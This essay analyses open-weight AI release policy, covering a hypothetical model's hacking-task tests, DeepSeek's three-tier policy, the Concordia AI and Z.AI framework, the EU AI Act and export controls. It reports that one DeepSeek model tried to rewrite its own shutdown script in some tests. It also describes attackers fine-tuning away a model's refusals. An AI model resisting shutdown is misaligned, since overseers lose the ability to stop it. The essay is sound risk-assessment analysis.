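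A developer could also require several institutions to approve any change to a model's loyalties. Suppose five institutions each hold part of a digital key, and any three can unlock the system used for fine-tuning. If a plotter has an independent 10% chance of winning over each institution, the chance of winning over at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if a single institution holds the key. The developer would still need to stop its own staff from copying the weights and retraining them elsewhere. The institutions would also have to be independent in practice, because five agencies that answer to the same president provide little more protection than one.

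## Under what conditions do developers and governments accept open release?

A developer can divide the key to a hosted model among several institutions, but it can't restrict access to weights it has already published. It therefore has to judge before release how dangerous the model could become in other people's hands. By late 2026 some developers had written down how they do this, and they mostly ask which kind of release a model is fit for. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's view that the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

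### One model from testing to release

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to publish the weights of its model, Heron. Its staff test Heron on 100 hacking tasks. It completes 5 with the hosted service's filters on and 18 with them off. The staff then fine-tune away Heron's refusals and train it on published attack code, as an attacker might, and it completes 34.

The company should use the last figure, because whoever last trained a downloaded model determines how it behaves. Few people could do this training well, but that reduces the risk only a little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing safety group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published in November 2026, points out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

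The company next applies the marginal-risk argument by comparing Heron with models that are already available. After the same hostile training, the best model that people can already download completes 30 of the tasks, and the best hosted model completes 52. If the company had compared Heron's filtered score of five with 30, it would have concluded that Heron adds nothing. When Heron is also tested after hostile training, it adds four tasks. Somebody has to examine those four, because they might be puzzles or they might include breaking into software that hospitals use.

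The company's options then include publishing the weights at once or delaying them while selected defenders use Heron to find and repair flaws. Delaying relies on the argument that a head start helps defenders. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August. According to the framework, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

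The company could also publish a weakened Heron. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models that are less able to carry out cyberattacks, according to a Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Before relying on this approach, the company has to repeat the hostile training on the weakened model. If that brings the model back to 33 tasks, attackers have lost almost nothing and honest security researchers have a worse tool. According to the framework, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

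The company could offer Heron only as a hosted service. That would keep the filters in place but exclude the bank that won't send its code to another company. Heron leads existing open models by only four tasks, so a delay of a few months seems reasonable, provided defenders use the time. If the staff change Heron's training or connect it to new tools during the delay, they should test it again.

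### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek had said that it published all its model weights under the MIT License, which lets people use and modify them freely. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of a new policy. The company still favours open weights, but it now requires separate approval to host a model and to release its weights for download.

DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading hosted ones in each area separately, because a model with mediocre average scores may still be unusually good at one dangerous task. The table is based on ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

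| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading hosted models | A comparison with "red lines" (outcomes it considers unacceptable), measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
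| L3 | At or above leading hosted models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

Heron would be in L2 for hacking, even if it were in L1 for everything else. To illustrate the safety margin, suppose a later Heron completes 52 tasks, level with the best hosted model, and experts put the red line at 60. If the company is confident that no attacker could get the model to complete more than four extra tasks, the total would be at most 56, and the margin is at least four. If a determined attacker could get it to complete 12 more, it could reach 64 and there is no margin. According to the framework, estimates of remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, so the margin should be wider.

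If DeepSeek finds the risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek also tests it without the filters of its hosted service, which downloaded copies lack. It had recent evidence that removing these filters can change a model's behavior. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

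Removing the filters is a weaker test than retraining the model, though, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. DeepSeek considers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the company treats a model that can deceive differently from one that is also inclined to. This distinction helps predict accidents but offers little protection against misuse, since anyone with the weights can train the model to have new inclinations.

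Outsiders will find it hard to check how DeepSeek applies the policy. DeepSeek sets its red lines mainly by expert judgement, and ChinaTechNews notes that it has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and staff, and they may invite outside experts. DeepSeek says that the people who test its models must be independent of those who manage releases, but both groups work for a company that gains from releasing. A future model's documentation will at least have to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish.

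Even so, the policy is a considerable change for a Chinese developer. The Bulgarian article cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only about 31 of them (3.6%).

### Green, yellow and red

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework also has three levels, but it sorts models by the risk that would remain after release. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release. In the red zone, it should suspend the release until it has reassessed the model.

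The framework bases these judgements on who could use the model, where they could use it, what it could do for them, and how well society could withstand the result. A model that finds software flaws might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, after hospitals have replaced their old computers. The framework also recommends stricter limits on open models than on equally capable hosted ones, because a hosting company can still filter requests and close accounts.

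This approach is better than only comparing a model with other models, because it requires developers to judge whether the total risk is tolerable. It is also harder to apply, since two companies can get similar scores on the same hacking test but may disagree about how quickly hospitals will install patches. The framework gives no formula for combining its four considerations, and Z.AI has a commercial interest in the result.

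OpenAI came close to following the framework with gpt-oss, because it trained a version of the model to behave as badly as possible before publishing the model. OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed. Meta has published many of its models, but according to the framework, Meta acknowledges in its own safety policy that methods for monitoring published models are immature.

### The American companies' positions

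In July 2026, OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA and many others signed an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It relies on the argument that outsiders can find and fix problems in open models, but as the title indicates, the signatories also regard open weights as a matter of national leadership. They can support open weights and still keep some models closed, as OpenAI does. Supporting open weights is also in NVIDIA's commercial interest, since people who run their own models need chips.

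Anthropic refused to sign, though it supports open weights for models without dangerous capabilities and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a blanket ban. Anthropic earns its money from hosted models, so it too has an interest in where the limit is set. The two camps disagree more about which capabilities make a model too dangerous to release, and who should decide, than about whether to allow open weights.

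### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act allows developers to publish weights, and it relieves them of some duties if they publish a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and business customers. This exemption is based on the argument that openness lets outsiders examine a model. Developers who use it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data because, according to the Act's preamble, open release doesn't necessarily reveal what they trained the model on.

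The relief ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. If Heron uses 50 billion weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25. The company must then notify the European Commission, though it can argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite its size. Unless that argument succeeds, the company must evaluate and attack the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

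Most of these duties work reasonably well before release, but incident reporting works poorly afterwards because the company can't see what people do with their copies. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also includes a form of the marginal-risk argument. It waives its security measures for a model that is less capable than one people can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

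Someone who modifies a model can become legally responsible for the new version. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which for Heron would be 4 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computation, and people who do it for criminal purposes wouldn't register with the Commission anyway.

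The US federal government has encouraged open release. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, supports open-weight models and calls for evaluations of leading Chinese ones. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. Such tests can warn agencies and companies about a model's weaknesses, but the center tests Chinese models after their release and has no power to withdraw them.

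China's rules have so far applied mostly to public online services inside the country, according to the Bulgarian article. In September 2026 a national standards committee issued a new version of its AI safety guidance, which warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get round their safeguards and resist shutdown. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a government crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet Chinese developers have kept publishing their models.

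### Why export controls miss published weights

Export controls require a seller to get permission before sending a sensitive product to certain countries or customers. They suit chips, which a manufacturer ships to an address. When someone posts a model's weights on a public website, people in any country can download them, and no exporter checks who they are.

US export regulations generally don't cover information published without restrictions. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open model would have removed some closed models from the controls. The department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. Even a stricter rule would not have let US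 officials stop a company in China from publishing its own model.

Governments can still restrict the chips developers need to train the next model. They can also cut foreigners off from a hosted service, as happened briefly with Claude Fable 5.

### When another developer publishes first

Suppose the company in Lyon keeps Heron private for a year. Two months later, a rival publishes a model that completes 40 of the hacking tasks. Attackers now have a better model than Heron, and defenders who would have preferred Heron have gone without it. The delay helped only if someone used those two months to repair flaws.

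Under DeepSeek's rules, the rival's release would also move Heron from L2 to L1, so Heron would no longer need a red-line analysis even though it hasn't changed. If a careless developer had published a model that completes 65 tasks, beyond the red line of 60, DeepSeek could assign its lowest tier to a new model that completes 62. The new model would still have to pass the ordinary safety assessment. This is somewhat reasonable, since withholding the second model would prevent little. But if a policy compares each release with the strongest earlier one, the least cautious developer can weaken everyone else's rules.

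If closed developers slow down, DeepSeek's release policy could become stricter. Liu's article for Yicai, published the day after DeepSeek's announcement, reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If hosted models improve more slowly and DeepSeek keeps its pace, DeepSeek's models will reach L3 sooner, and it will have to document a safety margin before publishing them. This depends on DeepSeek enforcing the policy when it has the most to gain from an exception, and Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

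Developers could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on when to release, but competitors who jointly hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed giving companies antitrust protection in return for scheduled releases. A schedule could give defenders time to prepare and reassure everyone else that they would eventually get the model. But an American antitrust exemption would give Chinese developers no reason to follow the same schedule. If they publish comparable models within a few months, American companies can't safely plan on a longer delay.
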